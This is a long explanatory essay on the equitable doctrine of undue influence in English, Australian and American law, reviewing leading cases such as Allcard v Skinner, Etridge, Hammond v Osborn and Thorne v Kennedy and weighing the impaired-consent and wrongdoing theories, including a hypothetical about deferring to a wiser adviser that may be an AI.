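# Undue influence and choices made on the advice of a more capable party

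## How courts set aside gifts and contracts made under another's influence

Courts can set aside gifts, contracts and wills made under undue influence. Typically, someone has given away property or signed a guarantee under the influence of a person they trusted, depended on or obeyed, and a court later declines to treat this as their free act. English judges developed the rules for gifts and contracts in the Court of Chancery, which administered equity, a body of law that developed alongside the common law to deal with cases where strict legal rights led to unjust results. Australian and American courts inherited those rules. Wills have a separate test, and *Parfitt v Lawless* (1872) held that undue influence may not be presumed in those cases. In this section, the influenced person is the one who made the gift or contract and whose independence is in question. The influencer is the one whose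 influence is in question, whether or not they gained from it.

In *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), a widow had settled property on a clergyman after he took over the management of her affairs. Lord Eldon, then Lord Chancellor, said that even if she knew what she was doing and meant to give him the property, the court had to ask "how the intention was produced". Judges still start from that question. He also asked whether her advisers had taken the care on her behalf that their position required. Lord Justice Ward quoted the passage in the Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) and concluded that a recipient does not defeat the claim merely by proving that the giver had the mental capacity to make the gift, understood it and intended it.

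Undue influence differs from incapacity, mistake and fraud. A person without capacity cannot understand the transaction, whereas an influenced person often understands it perfectly well. Adkinson (2008), in *Under the influence?*, quotes Lord Hobhouse's remark that the courts protect influenced people because of their weakness, not because they failed to understand. An influenced person may also have had every fact right, so undue influence does not require a mistake. Fraud ordinarily involves a lie, but undue influence need not. Adkinson calls undue influence "an equitable species of fraud", but Chancery lawyers used the word "fraud" for much conduct that involved no lie.

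Duress, which covers threats, is the ground closest to undue influence. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), Lord Nicholls, giving the leading speech in the House of Lords, recalled that the common law at first confined duress to blatant physical coercion such as personal violence. Chancery judges gave relief against subtler means. Duress has since widened, and it now overlaps considerably with undue influence where someone gave in to an unlawful threat.

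None of this makes persuasion unlawful. As Lord Nicholls observed, people try to influence one another's decisions all the time, and judges limit only the means. Radcliffe Chambers' *Undue Influence and Duress* (2019) quotes an old formula from *Hall v Hall*, a wills case, under which persuasion is permissible but becomes undue influence when pressure overpowers a person's will "without convincing the judgment". A husband who talks up the prospects of his business while asking his wife to guarantee its overdraft does not exert undue influence by doing so. Lord Nicholls thought a degree of hyperbole only natural there, in a passage reproduced in Hill's *Undue Influence* (2025), a barrister's survey of the cases. The formula is much less helpful in a case like Miss Allcard's, where a person she had promised to obey had completely won over her judgment.

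### *Allcard v Skinner*

Miss Allcard inherited from her father, a wealthy merchant, in 1868. In the same year her confessor, the Reverend Mr Nihill, introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood. Nihill, vicar of a parish in Shoreditch, had set it up with Miss Skinner, its Lady Superior, to do charitable work in London. For about eighteen months Miss Allcard visited the poor as an outside associate. She then entered as a postulant, and in August 1871 she became a full sister.

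A London correspondent set out the wording of the sisters' vows in an April 1887 article for the *Evening Star*, a New Zealand newspaper, which Papers Past preserves. A sister was to hear the Superior's voice as the voice of God, listen on her knees in silence and not defend herself. She was also to own nothing. According to the exhortation, it mattered little who received her things so long as she parted with them for ever. She was to write out the gift of her own free will and lay the deed on the altar at the ceremony where she took the habit. Another rule mattered more in court than the vow of poverty. Miss Allcard had promised not to seek advice from outsiders without Miss Skinner's consent, as Ridge (2003) recounts in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*.

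In *Allcard v Skinner*, Allen (2022) puts the gifts that Miss Allcard later tried to recover at £10,171. Six gifts of money between 1871 and 1876 made up £8,500 of this. She also transferred railway stock in 1874 and made a will in Miss Skinner's favour. Most of the money went on the sisterhood's charitable work, and Miss Allcard took part in spending it. She asked to leave more than once, and Miss Skinner told her that she was there for life. She left in 1879 and joined the Roman Catholic Church.

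Mr Justice Kekewich heard her case in January 1887 and dismissed it on the 31st. He focused mainly on when she first learned of the sisterhood's rules and resolved to live by them. She was then outside the sisterhood, knew what she was undertaking, and had a barrister brother to advise her. He concluded that she had acted on an "intelligent intention" of her own.

ICLR's *Allcard v Skinner*, the entry in the official law reports, records that the Court of Appeal heard the case in May and gave judgment on 9 July 1887. By then Miss Allcard was asking only for the two parcels of railway stock from 1874, which Miss Skinner still held. All three appeal judges were emphatic that neither Miss Skinner nor Mr Nihill had behaved badly. Lord Justice Lindley found "no pressure, except the inevitable pressure of the vows and rules", no deception and no unfair advantage, and neither of them had gained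 anything personally.

The claim survived at that point because the appeal judges disagreed with Kekewich about which moment to examine. Lord Justice Bowen said that a court should look at the giver's condition at the time of the gift. In 1874 Miss Allcard was living under a rule of obedience to the person who received the stock, and she could not consult anyone else without that person's permission. Lindley asked what would have happened if an independent person had explained to her that her promise did not bind her in law, that her vows had no legal force, and that she could not get the property back if she left. He thought it was impossible to say, because she never had the chance to consider it. He admitted some unease about going so far for a woman who had submitted willingly throughout. But she had made the gifts under a pressure that she could not resist while it lasted, and he held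 that she could take them back once it lifted.

Kekewich had said that if anyone had advised the giver against the gifts, she would have dismissed the advice as a temptation of the evil one. The appeal judges did not dispute this. Ridge notes that Miss Skinner's defence failed because the giver had no advice, even though advice would very probably have changed nothing. The recipient therefore had to show that the giver had a real opportunity to decide independently, and it was no defence that the giver would not have used it.

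Miss Allcard nevertheless recovered nothing, losing what is now the leading case on undue influence by two votes to one. She had left the sisterhood in 1879 but made no claim until March 1885, and she issued her writ that August. The *Spectator* reported on 5 February 1887 that her first Catholic director had dissuaded her from reclaiming the money, which suggests that she considered doing so early on. The *Evening Star*'s correspondent thought that another former sister, a Miss Merriman, had revived the idea by recovering her own property. Lindley and Bowen held that Miss Allcard could have recovered at least part of her property if she had not waited six years. Lord Justice Cotton dissented and would have allowed her claim in part.

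The facts of the case are also unusual. Most reported disputes about religious gifts involve someone who profited from them, and Ridge found no Australian decision in which giver and recipient shared a charitable purpose and nobody gained personally.

### The test in *Etridge*

Cotton had divided the cases into those where the recipient had expressly used influence to get the gift and those where the relations between the parties raised a presumption against the recipient. *Etridge* turned this division into the test that English courts now apply, and in 2024 the Master of the Rolls, a senior appeal judge, described Lord Nicholls's speech in the case as the most authoritative on the subject. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, heard eight appeals together. In each, a wife had charged her share of the family home to a bank as security for her husband's debts or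 those of his company. In seven, the bank wanted possession, and the wife argued that her husband had unduly influenced her and that the bank had notice of it. In the eighth, the wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her. Mrs Etridge failed, but some of the other wives succeeded.

A claimant can win by proving actual undue influence, which means that the influencer applied improper pressure or coercion, such as an unlawful threat. In *McCulloch v Fern* (2001), an Australian case that Ridge discusses, the leader of a sect used physical and psychological pressure to convince a follower that God wanted her to make a gift, which went towards the leader's mortgage. The judge found actual undue influence, though only as an alternative ground. A claimant who proves such pressure need not also prove that the transaction left her worse off, as the House of Lords held in *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*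 (1993). Lord Nicholls remarked, however, that people rarely litigate over transactions that did them no harm.

Evidence of pressure is often impossible to find, because influence within a close relationship may need no overt act. Someone already inclined to agree to whatever the other person proposes will sign a document when it arrives. In these cases the courts accept indirect proof, and the argument proceeds in stages.

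The claimant begins by proving a relationship of influence, usually by showing that she placed trust and confidence in the other party to look after her affairs. But Lord Nicholls refused to make trust the only criterion. He also listed dependence and vulnerability on one side, and ascendancy, domination or control on the other, each of which describes some of the cases. The relationship can be recent. In *Hartigan* (2002), an Australian woman of thirty-six gave a farm, her only substantial asset, to a Hare Krishna society. Nobody in the movement had influence over her beforehand, but the judge held that she came to trust the society's two representatives while negotiating the gift, and that this was enough.

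Next the claimant must point to a transaction that calls for explanation, meaning one that the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not account for. The wording goes back to Lindley in *Allcard*, who spoke of a gift too large to put down to "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives". Counsel in *Etridge* invited the House to drop this requirement and presume undue influence from the relationship alone. Lord Nicholls declined, because courts would then have to presume undue influence behind every birthday present from a child to a parent and every agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fee, and would rightly be ridiculed. He also discarded the label "manifest disadvantage", which earlier judges had attached to the requirement. It had led courts to puzzle over whether a wife's guarantee of her husband's overdraft was manifestly to her disadvantage, since she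 gets nothing for it directly but may live on what the business earns. He said that such a guarantee does not ordinarily call for explanation, because wives often have good reasons to sign one.

When the claimant has proved both the relationship and the transaction, the court will infer undue influence unless the other side gives a satisfactory explanation. This inference is called the presumption of undue influence. Lord Nicholls explained that the full burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, stays with the claimant. Only the evidential burden shifts, so the other side must produce evidence or expect to lose. He compared the presumption to the rule in accident cases by which a court infers negligence from an event that does not normally happen without it. He illustrated it with *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), in which an impoverished father had got his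 children to charge their future inheritance with his mortgage debts. No direct evidence showed that he had pressed them, but none of the children was fully free of his control and none seemed to know anything of business, so he had to explain the transaction. The children won after he failed to appear in court.

The same two requirements apply to an ordinary commercial bargain. Estates Gazette reports a dispute over an option that the holders could exercise after three years if the other party had not finished building a bungalow. The bungalow was not finished, the holders exercised the option, and a deputy judge enforced it. The party who had failed to build appealed and defeated the option by relying on undue influence. The court considered each of Lord Nicholls's two prerequisites.

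Not all Australian lawyers accept this account of the burden. Ridge hoped that Australian courts would not follow *Etridge* in merging presumed undue influence into actual undue influence. Bigwood (2026), in *Rescuing 'Fiduciary' Undue Influence Law in Australia?*, argues that on the older approach the claimant proves a risky relationship and the recipient then bears a full burden of persuading the court that the consent was free and informed, so no burden shifts. In many disputes the outcome will be the same, but it can differ when neither side has much evidence, which is fairly common when the influenced person has died.

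To rebut the presumption, the recipient has to show that the influenced person exercised an independent will. Proof that she understood the transaction is not enough, for the reason Lord Eldon gave. The usual evidence is that she had advice from someone independent of the influencer. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1929), the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, said that the most obvious way to rebut the presumption, and sometimes the only way, was to show that a qualified independent adviser had explained the nature and effect of the gift. Other evidence may also be enough. Advice may fail to rebut the presumption, since a person can fully understand it and still sign because the influencer wants her to. Lord Nicholls treated whether the advice had an "emancipating effect" on the person as a question of fact. He and Lord Scott also set minimum steps for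 a solicitor advising a wife in such a case. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable party, the more cogent the explanation must be to rebut the presumption.

### Relationships in which courts presume influence

In most cases the claimant has to prove that the relationship was one of influence. For a short list of relationships she need prove only that the relationship existed. Lord Nicholls gave five examples:

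- parent and child
- guardian and ward
- trustee and beneficiary
- solicitor and client
- medical adviser and patient

In some relationships, courts presume influence irrebuttably. A guardian, who has legal charge of a child's person or property, may not bring evidence that his ward was headstrong and never listened to him. The presumption is irrebuttable when one party is vulnerable and dependent, and people in that position do not normally make substantial gifts to the other. The standard case is a young person who has just come of age. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Taylor* (1850), a daughter who had just reached majority and still lived with her parents signed a deed for the benefit of one of them and received nothing real in return. The Court ordered the property returned to her, but in that case the parents had also misled her.

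Nineteenth-century courts were especially strict about gifts from clients to their solicitors. A case list titled *Undue Influence* (2019) includes *Tomson v Judge* (1855), in which a client who was very fond of his solicitor conveyed land to him worth more than £1,200. The deed looked like a sale for £1,000, but the land was a gift. The court set the gift aside under a stricter rule than the modern one, which lets a solicitor try to show that the client decided independently.

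Courts distinguish presumed influence from presumed undue influence. Suppose a ward comes of age and gives her guardian a watch. The court presumes that he had influence over her, and he cannot contest this. It does not presume that he misused that influence, because a watch is an ordinary token of gratitude, so she must prove actual pressure if she wants it back. If she signs over her house instead, the transaction calls for explanation. The court then presumes undue influence, and the guardian must show that the gift was not the product of his influence. He can do so by showing, for example, that she took advice from someone with no tie to him and then made up her own mind.

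Husband and wife are not on the list of relationships in which courts automatically presume influence. The Australian judge Sir Owen Dixon explained in 1939 that Chancery judges knew husbands could exploit their wives' confidence, but that there is nothing strange in a wife making her husband a large gift out of affection. Banker and customer are not normally on the list either. Grandparent and grandchild also appear to be excluded, since LSJ's *Undue influence after Bosschieter v Howitt* describes an Australian case in which the court had to examine the dealings between a woman in her nineties and her granddaughter directly. It is less clear whether religious advisers are included. Allen reads *Allcard* as having put them on the list, while Ridge observes that modern courts seldom rely on the category and look at the particular relationship instead. She thinks there is a good argument for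 abolishing the automatic categories.

A claimant whose relationship is not on the list can still succeed and only has to provide some extra proof, as *Wu v Wu* (2024) shows. Mr Wu was eighty-five when he and his wife transferred their jointly owned home in Canberra to one of their two daughters. He had poor English, deferred to his wife on all financial matters, owned little else of value and took no independent advice. Without needing any presumption about marriage, the appeal court found on the evidence that Mrs Wu had a dominating influence over her husband and that such a large and improvident transfer called for explanation. The daughter offered no real evidence that her father had decided independently of her mother, so the presumption of undue influence stood.

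### What follows when the claim succeeds

A gift or contract made under undue influence is voidable, which means it is valid, and property passes under it, until the person entitled to do so chooses to have it set aside. A void act never has any effect, so nobody has to choose to set it aside and no such choice can expire. Treating the gift as voidable suits undue influence because the giver may still be content with the gift once the influence is gone, and nobody else should then undo it for them. If they die before choosing, the right can pass to those who represent the estate. In *Quek v Beggs* (1990), another of Ridge's Australian cases, a terminally ill woman had given most of her assets to her Baptist pastor and others. She never changed her mind, but her children sued after her death and won.

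Property passes before the transaction is set aside, so it may be in a third person's hands by the time anyone complains. A recipient who paid nothing can lose it even if blameless. In *Wu*, the daughter held the house subject to her father's claim although it was her mother who had influenced him, and it made no difference whether the daughter knew. A bank that has lent money relying on a charge is better protected, which is why the wives in *Etridge* had to argue that their banks were on notice.

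The remedy is rescission, in which the court undoes the transaction and each side returns what it received. Often they can no longer return everything. Miss Allcard had taken part in spending her money on the poor and the convent, and on appeal she claimed only the stock that still existed. Judges adjust the order to the circumstances. In *Wu*, the husband and wife had owned the house jointly, and Mrs Wu had died. The court ordered that the daughter held a half share on trust for Mr Wu. Bigwood describes the court as aiming at practical justice among everyone concerned.

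The influenced person can also lose the right to rescind, for example by confirming the transaction, which means deciding to let it stand once free of the influence. The decision has to be a real one. Lord Thurlow (1790) questioned whether a man had confirmed a tainted bond when he replaced it with a new one because he believed that his creditor could enforce the old. The man had given the new bond to be released from an obligation that never properly bound him. The Court of Appeal cited Lord Thurlow's decision in *Yorkshire Bank v Tinsley* (2004), where a husband had charged the matrimonial home several times and undue influence had affected the earliest charges.

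A claimant can also lose the right to set a transaction aside through delay, which lawyers call laches. There is no fixed time limit. In *Lazard Brothers v Fairfield Properties* (1977), Vice-Chancellor Megarry said that if it is just for the claimant to have the remedy, a court should not withhold it merely because she was slow. Time also tends to count only once the influence has ended, since a person still under it can hardly be blamed for not complaining. Miss Allcard had been out of the sisterhood for six years, had thought about her money, and had left it there. Mr Wu sued eleven years after giving up his home, but his wife, on whom he had depended for every financial decision, had died only two years before he sued. The court held that his daughter had no defence of delay.

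## The view that the influenced person did not decide independently

If Miss Allcard had sued promptly, Miss Skinner would have had to return at least part of Miss Allcard's property, although all three appeal judges thought that Miss Skinner had behaved properly. One explanation is the impaired-consent view, on which courts set aside a gift or contract because the influenced person did not decide independently, whatever the other party did.

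The best-known statement of this view is Birks and Chin's *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1997). Birks and Chin object to treating undue influence as "victimisation", which implies wicked exploitation by the defendant, and base it instead on the claimant's "excessive dependence". They would have courts treat cases where someone gave in to improper pressure as duress. In the remaining cases, which they regard as true undue influence, the sole ground for relief makes no reference to the recipient's conduct. It is that the relationship deprived the claimant of her autonomy and thereby markedly impaired her capacity to make an independent judgment.

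The argument for this view is that a gift transfers property because the owner decided to give it. If she did not really decide, the recipient has no good reason to keep the property, however good his character. Courts already treat mistaken payments this way. Someone who receives money meant for another person must ordinarily return it even though he has done nothing wrong, and nobody thinks the order punishes him. The view also easily fits *Wu v Wu*, where the daughter lost half the house because of her mother's influence, whether or not she knew about it.

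Senior judges have accepted part of this. In the Privy Council's *Nature Resorts Ltd v First Citizens Bank Ltd* (2022), a company that owned an estate in Tobago tried to escape a mortgage by arguing that a lawyer had unduly influenced its owner. The company lost, but Lord Briggs and Lord Burrows said that undue influence arises where one party's influence means the other "does not exercise a free judgment, independent of" the influencer in making the transaction. *Undue Influence (Collatory Case)* (Hill, 2024) reproduces the passage in which they cited Birks and Chin for the point that undue influence need not be a civil wrong. They also quoted Lord Justice Mummery's statement in *Niersmans v Pesticcio* (2004) that a court may set a transaction aside even when nobody could criticise the recipient's conduct as wrongful. But they did not adopt "excessive dependence" as the test, and in the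 passage they quoted, Mummery based the rule on public policy and called the influenced person "the victim".

### *Hammond v Osborn*

The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) is the hardest English case for anyone who thinks that an innocent recipient should keep a gift. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher in his seventies, a bachelor who lived alone in Essex. Around Easter 1998 a neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him in distress outside a supermarket, holding on to the railings. She helped him home and began doing his shopping and having tea with him. That July she found him collapsed under his kitchen table, where he had apparently been for two days. When he came out of hospital in October, she began providing two of his daily meals and paying his bills from his account, with his written authority. She thought of herself as being like a daughter to him.

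Over the following year Mr Pritler told her three times that he would like to give her his savings, and each time she let the subject drop. In September 1999 he fell again and went back into hospital. That evening he told her where to find the papers for his investments and asked her to cash them all in and keep the money. Her son, a former bank branch manager, went through the papers with her at her house, and the total left her "flabbergasted". In October she received £297,005 in four cheques, three of which Mr Pritler had signed.

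The gift took about 91.6% of his liquid assets. He still had some £27,000 in the bank, a house worth about £130,000 and an income of about £14,000 a year after tax. But cashing in the investments had exposed him to a tax bill of £49,670.92, roughly £22,000 more than the cash he had left. Mrs Osborn had asked him whether he was sure, but she had not told him the total or what share of his savings it was, and they had not discussed tax. Nobody else had advised him. He died that November without a will, and one of his cousins, Margaret Hammond, sued on behalf of the estate.

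The trial judge, Mr Justice Mackay, upheld the gift. He believed Mrs Osborn, with some exceptions, and found that the idea had come entirely from Mr Pritler, who had been thinking about it for nearly a year without any encouragement from her. The judge admitted that the size of the gift counted heavily against her, and he called the tax consequences "disastrous". But Mr Pritler had kept his house and his pension, and he had a good idea that the investments were substantial. Mrs Osborn was unhappily married, and he wanted to give her the means to leave her husband and set up on her own. His ties to his own relatives were very weak. The judge could not imagine Mrs Osborn leaving him to pay the tax out of what remained.

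On appeal, Mrs Osborn conceded that the relationship and the size of the gift raised the presumption of undue influence, so she had to rebut it. Sir Martin Nourse asked whether Mr Pritler had made the gift "only after full, free and informed thought about it". He thought this could not be said of a man who knew neither the amount of the gift nor its effect on his finances. Lord Justice Ward found most of the trial judge's points irrelevant. The fact that the gift was Mr Pritler's own idea, and not a whim, showed only that he knew what he was doing and that Mrs Osborn had not pushed him. He had been in the same relationship with her throughout the year he spent thinking about it. Her willingness to pay the tax could not have affected his decision, because there was no evidence that she had told him of it.

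Mrs Osborn's counsel mainly argued that a recipient rebuts the presumption by showing that her conduct was unimpeachable. The facts did not fit this argument well. After Mr Pritler's death she had told the family's solicitor that she held no papers. She later told his firm that she knew of no shares, and of no accounts beyond Mr Pritler's two at his bank, although she had helped to cash in his investments. The trial judge accepted that her husband had ordered her to keep quiet and that she was afraid of him. Sir Martin thought that this largely excused her, but he would not call her conduct unimpeachable. He added that the result would have been the same even if it had been. Lord Justice Ward was "quite prepared to accept" that she had done nothing reprehensible, but he too ordered the gift undone.

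Counsel had relied on Lord Nicholls's remark in *Etridge* that a relationship of trust and a transaction calling for explanation are together evidence that the defendant abused his influence. If the presumption were only about abuse, Mr Justice Mackay's finding that Mrs Osborn had not betrayed Mr Pritler's trust would have rebutted it. The impaired-consent view explains why that finding was not enough: she had to prove that Mr Pritler had decided independently, and evidence of her own honesty could not prove that. Lord Justice Ward took guidance from a line in the textbook *Snell's Equity*: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence."

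The judgments fit that line less well than they might. Mrs Osborn lost largely because of what Mr Pritler did not know. Sir Martin was prepared to assume that a recipient's own explanation could sometimes be full enough to rebut the presumption, so she might have won if her son had written down the figures and Mr Pritler had read them. Yet a man can know every figure and still be just as dependent on his neighbour. Ignorance is some evidence that a person did not think independently, since people who are deliberating tend to ask how much they are giving away. It is not very strong evidence, because many people are careless with money without being under anyone's influence.

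Both judges also gave public policy as the reason for the rule, quoting Lord Justice Cotton's statement in *Allcard* that courts intervene to stop people abusing such relationships. That policy would explain the result without any theory of consent. *Hammond* is therefore firm authority that innocence is no defence in a case of presumed undue influence, but much weaker authority for Birks and Chin's explanation of that rule.

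### *Thorne v Kennedy*

Unlike Mr Pritler, who had no advice, Ms Thorne in the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) had excellent advice and did not follow it. She was a thirty-six-year-old from Eastern Europe with no substantial assets when she met Mr Kennedy through a website in 2006. He was a sixty-seven-year-old property developer with at least $18 million. He told her very early on that he would marry her if he liked her, but that she would have to sign a paper because his money was for his children. In February 2007 she moved to Australia to live with him, and they set the wedding for 30 September.

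About eleven days before the wedding, Mr Kennedy told Ms Thorne that they were going to see solicitors about an agreement, and that there would be no wedding unless she signed it. The next day she learned its terms from Ms Harrison, an independent family law specialist, while Mr Kennedy waited outside in the car. By then he had flown in her parents and sister, and her dress was made. Under the agreement she would get nothing if the couple separated within three years, and a single payment of $50,000, adjusted for inflation, if they separated later without children. Ms Harrison told her not to sign. Ms Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement Ms Harrison had ever seen.

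Ms Thorne signed four days before the wedding. In November she signed a second agreement in nearly identical terms, which replaced the first. Ms Harrison had again urged her not to, and Mr Kennedy had telephoned during their meeting to ask how much longer she would be. The couple separated in 2011 and Ms Thorne asked the court to set both agreements aside. The trial judge, Judge Demack, did so. She found that Ms Thorne had been powerless to do anything except sign, and relied on six circumstances in combination:

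- her financial inequality with Mr Kennedy
- her lack of permanent status in Australia
- her reliance on him "for all things"
- her emotional attachment to the relationship and the prospect of having a child
- her emotional preparation for the marriage
- the publicness of the wedding

Judge Demack called this duress. An appeal court reversed her decision, partly because she had not found any unlawful or illegitimate pressure. The High Court restored her orders. In a joint judgment, five of the seven judges said her findings were better described as undue influence.

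The majority reasoned that whether an act is free depends on how far the person was constrained in assessing the alternatives and deciding between them. Her capacity for judgment must have been at least "markedly sub-standard", a phrase they took from Birks and Chin, because of the effect of another person's will on her mind, but she need not have become an automaton. Pressure can have that effect whether or not it is improper, so they did not need to decide whether Mr Kennedy's ultimatum was illegitimate. They declined to presume influence between engaged couples, because people now become engaged in such varied circumstances, and relied on the direct evidence.

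The majority treated Ms Harrison's advice as supporting Ms Thorne's case, although it would ordinarily have been Mr Kennedy's best defence. Ms Thorne had signed terms that she knew to be grossly unreasonable even for a prenuptial agreement, and a court could treat this as a sign that she was not choosing freely. This reasoning fits the impaired-consent view, on which advice matters only for its effect on the person who receives it.

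Justice Gordon also held that the agreements could not stand, but rejected undue influence as the reason. Ms Thorne understood the agreements and the advice, she loved Mr Kennedy, and she wanted to marry him and have a child. He would not marry her on any other terms. If she believed that she had no choice but to sign, she was right, and Justice Gordon thought that the accuracy of this belief was evidence against any impairment of her will. Having few or no options does not show that a person has lost the ability to decide. Justice Gordon would have set the agreements aside for unconscionable conduct alone, which means taking unfair advantage of someone whose special disadvantage prevents her from protecting her own interests.

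Both judgments cite Birks and Chin, and it is not obvious which follows the essay more closely. Birks and Chin wanted to move the pressure cases into duress, and an ultimatum eleven days before a wedding looks like pressure. Ms Thorne depended on Mr Kennedy for her home and her right to stay in the country, but she did not defer to his opinion of the agreement, which she knew to be terrible. To that extent Justice Gordon has the stronger case. However, one of the trial judge's findings supports the majority. Ms Harrison explained what would happen if Mr Kennedy left, but Ms Thorne never considered that he might. Someone with bad options can still consider them all, and she did not. Bigwood has criticised the majority's approach.

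All seven judges found that Mr Kennedy had taken unfair advantage of Ms Thorne, so the case does not test how the law should treat an influencer who behaved well. Its facts fit Sheehan's objection, in *Defendant Sided Unjust Factors Revised*, that Birks and Chin offer a misleading choice between impaired consent and wicked exploitation, because undue influence is concerned with both.

### How much dependence is excessive?

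Nearly everyone relies on experts. A patient agrees to an operation because her surgeon recommends it, and a house buyer signs the documents his solicitor puts in front of him. If depending on someone else's judgment were enough to establish undue influence, many ordinary decisions would be open to challenge.

Birks and Chin guard against this by setting a high threshold. They require the impairment to be marked and the loss of autonomy to be, in a phrase Justice Gordon quoted, "serious and exceptional". These words give a judge no way to measure the loss, and both Justice Gordon and the majority in *Thorne* accepted that the question is one of degree. The term "sub-standard" also presupposes a standard. If that standard is how independently people ordinarily decide things, it will fall as people rely more on their advisers, and a degree of deference that would once have alarmed a court may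 come to look normal.

A better reply is that judges ask whether a person exercised independent judgment in a particular transaction, not in general. A patient may leave every medical decision to her doctor and still decide for herself whether to give him her house. The definition in *Nature Resorts* concerns free judgment "in relation to the making of a transaction". Justice Gordon quoted a similar formula from Sir Owen Dixon, and an older one from the textbook writer Ashburner about independent judgment "in the matter in question".

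In the Privy Council case *Della Vallery Nolan nee Jude and another v Vandyke Jude* (2024), Austin Jude, a businessman in St Lucia, was ill and needed help to divide land he owned jointly with an associate. He turned to his son Vandyke, a lawyer in California, with whom he had once come to blows and had not spoken for nearly eight years. Vandyke negotiated the division. In July 2007, two months before he died, Austin transferred his interests in a large number of plots to Vandyke, mostly as gifts. Two of Austin's daughters sued, and the Eastern Caribbean Court of Appeal set the transfers aside because Austin had taken no independent advice.

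The Privy Council restored them. Lord Burrows accepted that a lawyer has influence over his client as a matter of law, and he refused to divide that influence according to which transactions fell within the lawyer's job. But he held that ordinary motives explained the gifts and that, even if they had not, Austin had exercised a free and independent judgment. In the trial judge's words, Austin still wanted to "call the shots". He had given another daughter, Diane, authority to act for him, but had then made her sign an agreement to consult him on everything.

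Austin Jude and Mr Pritler were both old and ill. Each relied on the person to whom he made large gifts, and neither took independent advice. But Austin left evidence that he kept control of his decisions, which a quarrelsome man is more likely to do than a grateful one. Mr Pritler may have been equally firm in his own mind, but he had done nothing that would prove it.

Looking at one transaction solves only part of the problem. It deals with the patient who gives her doctor a house, but not with the patient who has an operation only because he told her to, since she deferred to him on that very decision. Her decision would survive a challenge because ordinary motives account for it, since ill people commonly accept treatment. But the ordinariness of the transaction does not show that she decided independently. A defender of the impaired-consent view can say that courts treat it as evidence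 that she did, because they have little reason to suspect a decision that most people would make anyway. This is plausible for most cases, but the view still explains little about someone who defers completely and does something ordinary.

Perhaps the distinction should be between using an adviser's judgment and handing over the decision. Austin let his son negotiate but kept the choice of who got the land. Someone who treats a surgeon's opinion as very strong evidence, but would refuse if she learned something that mattered to her, has also kept the choice. This distinction would explain most of the cases. But it makes the result depend on how a person would have reacted to something that never happened, which is hard to prove, especially after she has died.

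### A benevolent and much wiser adviser

Suppose a woman has an adviser, either a person or an AI system, that has nothing to gain and has far better judgment than she does. Its advice has turned out well for twenty years, and she has stopped asking for reasons. It now tells her to give her house to her niece and move in with the niece, and she signs the deed the next day. The advice is good, and she will be happier living with her niece.

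On the impaired-consent view, the giver could probably have the gift set aside, and the niece could lose the house without having influenced anyone. The giver depends on the adviser, and the gift of a house calls for explanation. Proof that the adviser was honest, disinterested and right would not show that the giver had made up her own mind, just as Mrs Osborn's honesty did not show that Mr Pritler had made up his. Arguing that the giver might well have agreed if she had thought about it would not be enough either. Lord Justice Lindley thought it impossible to say what Miss Allcard would have done with independent advice, and he did not count this in Miss Skinner's favour.

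This view puts more transactions at risk of being set aside when the advice is excellent than when it is merely fair. The better an adviser's record, the more sensible it is to stop checking its advice, and the more a sensible person will depend on it. A mediocre adviser's mistakes keep its clients alert. Someone who thinks the doctrine is meant to protect people from harm will find this result perverse.

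Birks and Chin's supporters can reply that a court that sets the gift aside holds only that the woman did not decide on it independently, not that it was a bad idea or that the adviser behaved badly. The gift is voidable, so she can let it stand. But she can make that choice properly only when she is free of the influence, and she has no reason to leave an adviser that is always right. The adviser could do more for her at the start by setting out its reasons and the case against them, then waiting until she had formed her own view. Sir Martin Nourse left this possibility open when he accepted that even an explanation from the recipient might be full enough.

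Justice Gordon's reasoning suggests a different defence of the gift. Justice Gordon took Ms Thorne's correct belief about her options as a sign that Ms Thorne's judgment was working. The woman's belief that her adviser knows better is also correct, and she has twenty years of evidence for it, so her decision to defer might be an exercise of independent judgment. But that judgment was about the adviser, and a court would ask about her decision to give away the house, just as the appeal judges in *Allcard* asked about the gifts and not about the earlier decision to join the sisterhood.

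## The view that the stronger party misused trust, or might have

A lawyer who thinks that the niece should keep the house will probably say that nobody took advantage of the woman who gave it away. This argument relies on the wrongdoing view, which holds that courts give relief because the stronger party misused their influence. If the adviser behaved honestly and fairly, a court has no reason to undo the gift. The preventive view also focuses on the stronger party but does not require proof of misuse. Trust gives people chances to enrich themselves that outsiders can rarely see, so on this view anyone who gains from a person who trusts them must show that the person decided freely and with full information.

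### Influence that someone misused

Lord Nicholls's speech in *Etridge* is the main English authority for the wrongdoing view. He said that the law aims to stop people abusing their influence over others, and he divided undue influence into two forms of "unacceptable conduct". The first is overt pressure or coercion, and the second is taking unfair advantage of ascendancy over another person, typically by "preferring his own interests" to those of the person who trusted him. He also cautioned trial judges against condemning husbands too readily. In law, he said, "undue influence means that influence has been misused", and a husband who acts as a reasonable husband would in the circumstances has not misused it.

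A stronger party can misuse trust without making threats or telling lies. Lord Nicholls gave the example of a wife who leaves the couple's major financial decisions to her husband. He owes her candour and fairness, so he abuses his influence if he puts his own interests first when deciding for both of them. Birks and Chin's phrase "wicked exploitation" therefore makes the wrongdoing view sound narrower than it is.

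In the same speech, Lord Nicholls also said that a means of persuasion is unacceptable whenever a court could not fairly treat the resulting consent as the expression of a person's free will. That is harder to reconcile with this view. It makes the wrong depend on the quality of the consent, which is where Birks and Chin begin, so both sides can quote him.

Bigwood (2011), in *Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand*, gives a fuller defence of looking for a wrong, drawing on earlier work that includes his book *Exploitative Contracts* (2003). He starts from the view that people should be free to dispose of their property as they see fit, however foolishly, without judges second-guessing them. A judge therefore needs a reason to interfere beyond thinking the bargain a bad one. For Bigwood, that reason is "victimisation", the word that Birks and Chin rejected. A person can victimise another by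 extorting a benefit, but also by passively accepting one in unconscionable circumstances.

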